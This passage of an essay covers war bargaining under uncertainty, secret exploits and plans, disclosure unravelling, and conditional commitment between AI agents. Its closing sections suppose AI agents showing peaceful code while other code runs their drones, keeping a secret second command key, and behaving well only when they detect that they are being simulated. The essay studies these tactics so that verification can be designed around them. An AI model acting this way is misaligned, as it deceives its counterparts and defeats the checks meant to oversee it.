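Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds the same pattern in a model of a government dividing resources with an opposing group whose military power is uncertain. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when it is high. Better inputs can therefore prevent a war, even when a safe deal was already available, by making the government less willing to risk one.

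### Weapons that lose their value once known

A software exploit may be very valuable until the other side finds and fixes the flaw. A side can prove that it has an exploit without revealing how it works. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents zero-knowledge proofs of known flaws in earlier versions of real software, including the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. But if the proof reveals which program has the flaw, the rival can search that program or stop using it.

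Even the news that a secret exists can help others discover it. Gidney (2026), who helped design quantum circuits that Google kept secret, describes an example in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. About two months after Google published its proofs about the circuits, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published a way to build circuits that need similar resources. Schrottenloher had a head start because Gidney's team had already explained the key technique in a paper on another problem.

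Gidney doubts that the secret would have lasted long anyway. The announcement drew attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies also learned from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. A military secret might leave fewer clues in published papers, but a rival would have a stronger reason to look for them.

A simulation could let B benefit from an exploit without announcing it first. B would enter it as a sealed input, and A could learn of it only by getting a worse result than it expected. But A might suspect an exploit before signing. In one forum participant's example, the loser of a war hands 20 units to the winner, and fighting costs the winner 2 units and the loser 10. A is sure to win unless B has an exploit, in which case each side has a 50% chance of winning. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has one. A can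 spend 3 units to search its systems and fix any flaw before fighting.

If A accepts the simulation, it gets 20 when B has no exploit and breaks even on average when B has one, so it can expect 10. If it searches its systems and then attacks, it gets 20 − 2 − 3 = 15. A therefore refuses the simulation.

Letting the simulated A search its systems first doesn't solve the problem. B would then expect to lose the simulation and give up 20. If B had an exploit, it could instead attack at once, before the real A had searched. It would have an even chance of gaining 18 or losing 30, an average loss of only 6.

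The example depends on the search being reliable and costing little. If it cost more than 8, A would do better to accept the original simulation. Even if A accepted it, B might hesitate to enter the exploit, because a suspicious result could prompt A to find and fix the flaw before their next dispute.

### Plans and the value of surprise

Commanders can sometimes prove their strength easily. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, describes how Confederate forces surrounded the Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862 and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several such demands and thought the Confederates might be bluffing. A Confederate general let Wilder ride along their lines and count the artillery. Wilder saw that his position was hopeless and surrendered.

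Showing the guns did little to help Wilder fight, because the Confederates' advantage was overwhelming. Revealing a plan that depends on surprise is different. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a fairly accurate idea of how many troops the United States had sent. Both sides expected a direct attack on Kuwait to cause around 10,000 American casualties, which American leaders considered too many. But the Americans had a plan to go around the Iraqi army through the western desert, and they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties from it.

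Lindsey argues that the United States could have proved at almost no cost that this "left hook" was possible. The attack relied on satellite navigation receivers, and Iraqi agents could have bought similar ones in shops and tested them. But revealing the plan would have given Iraq time to move its defences, which explains why the United States kept it secret. The case doesn't show that Iraq would have given way if it had known.

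Lindsey's model shows when keeping a plan secret is worth a war. Suppose B has a plan that wins with probability 0.8 if A defends the wrong place and 0.4 if A defends the right one. If B reveals the plan, A will defend the right place. In the model the two sides then divide the savings from avoiding war equally, which gives B a settlement worth 0.4. If B keeps the plan secret and fights, at a cost of 0.05, it gets

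0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) − 0.05 = 0.35 + 0.4r

where r is the chance that A defends the wrong place. This is more than 0.4 whenever r is above one in eight. B may therefore prefer war even though it could prove its strength for free.

Weak states also fight in this model, because a rival that overestimates them may defend against an attack they couldn't make. Overestimating a rival therefore doesn't always make war less likely. In 1756, exaggerated reports of French preparations led Britain to keep troops and ships at home against an invasion across the English Channel. France had abandoned any such plan and instead seized the poorly defended British island of Minorca.

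A simulation can preserve the value of surprise if both sides seal their plans before either knows the other's. The simulated A then has to defend without knowing B's plan, as it would in a real war, and B has less reason to refuse a settlement. Secret equipment, such as the landing craft, is harder to deal with. The Allied plan for the 1944 Normandy landings relied on secret mobile harbours, which let the Allies bring in supplies without first capturing a port. To give the plan full credit, a simulator would have needed proof that the harbours existed, but letting German inspectors see them would have revealed their purpose.

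### When silence gives a secret away

If B could prove its strength but doesn't, A can draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose B's strength is equally likely to be 80, 112, 144 or 176, and B loses nothing by proving it. B would do better to prove a strength of 144 or 176 than to let A assume the average, 128. A should therefore take silence to mean 80 or 112, which average 96. But then B would also gain by proving a strength of 112, so if B stays silent, A can infer that its strength is 80.

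Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the argument in 1981. Unravelling can make possession proofs much more useful. If B wants to look strong and proves that it has at least 144, A can infer that B has exactly 144, because B would have proved 176 if it had 176. A then doesn't need a separate completeness proof.

The reasoning works only if B wants to look as strong as possible and A knows that B could prove its strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews research on cases where it fails. In one, A is unsure whether B has any means of proof. Suppose half of all Bs can't prove their strength. If those with 144 or 176 do so whenever they can, the average strength of a silent B is about 117, so a B with 112 is better off staying silent.

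Burdensome proofs cause a similar problem. If giving a proof were as bad for B as losing more than 32 units of strength, a B with 112 units would never give one, because A would credit it with at least 80 without one.

Unravelling can also fail if the proof exposes other information. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong, or which of two places is its weak point. Inspectors measuring the army's strength would also discover the weak point.

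Suppose country 1 would gain 10 by attacking the weak point but lose 15 by attacking the wrong place. Without inspections, it would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it could attack the weak point and gain 10. Country 2 may therefore refuse inspectors even if its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it will offer country 2 too little, and country 2 will fight if its army is strong.

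### Disclosure with conditions attached

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side discloses its secrets only if the other has committed to use them in an agreed way. Country 2 might open its bases only if country 1 has bound itself to accept a certain division and not to exploit the weak point. If country 1 hasn't, country 2 reveals nothing and follows a strategy that punishes country 1.

They prove that agents able to make such commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could get if the others punished it. These include every efficient outcome that meets this condition, so the agents can avoid a war that wastes resources. In the simplest version, each agent cooperates only with agents that have submitted exactly the commitments it expects. That would be fragile in practice, because two developers might write equally fair commitments in different ways.

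In a more flexible version, the agents submit programs that run each other to see whether the other will disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could go on checking each other forever. To prevent this, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without completing the check, and a shared random signal makes the programs do so at the same time. A rival can exploit this, but its average gain is at most

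M[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]

where M is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. With ε at 1 percent, this is about 2 percent of M.

The programs also must not be able to detect how many layers of simulation they are in. A program that could detect that it was only being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and then cheat in the real game.

All these results assume that disclosure is verifiable, meaning that an agent may keep its secret but can't present a false one. For B's drones, the whole chain from the hangar to the simulator must already work. Conditional disclosure gives an honest host a reason to let inspectors in, but it doesn't help them recognise a dummy. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal and acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities it requires.

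### Checking a copied agent

An AI agent might try to prove its commitments by giving its rival a copy of its code. The rival could read the code, or run it to see whether it kept its promises. But DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the agent would still have to show that this code governs its behaviour. It could hand over peaceful code while different code controlled its drones.

A hash can show that a copy of the agent's code is identical to a file the agent committed to earlier, and a signed statement from a chip may show that the chip is running that file. This supports the claim that the agent has a system with this code, but the rival also needs to know that nothing else can command the agent's forces. The agent could set its drones to obey only orders signed by the inspected system, and inspectors could test this by sending unsigned orders. They would still have trouble ruling out a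 secret second key that the drones also accept.

Sharing code may also let a rival read the agent's secrets, which is the problem conditional disclosure is meant to solve. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents might keep the code for their strategy separate from their private information, so that they could show the code without revealing the information. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would examine each other's full code and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its contents. Each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't rigged the box.

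Another forum participant suggested that the two agents jointly design a new AI to pursue a compromise between their goals, build it at a site they both monitored, gradually hand over their resources to it and then shut themselves down. Neither agent would have to inspect the other's old code. B would prove that it had 500 drones by giving them to the new AI. A would still have to look for any drones, or copies of B, that B had kept back.
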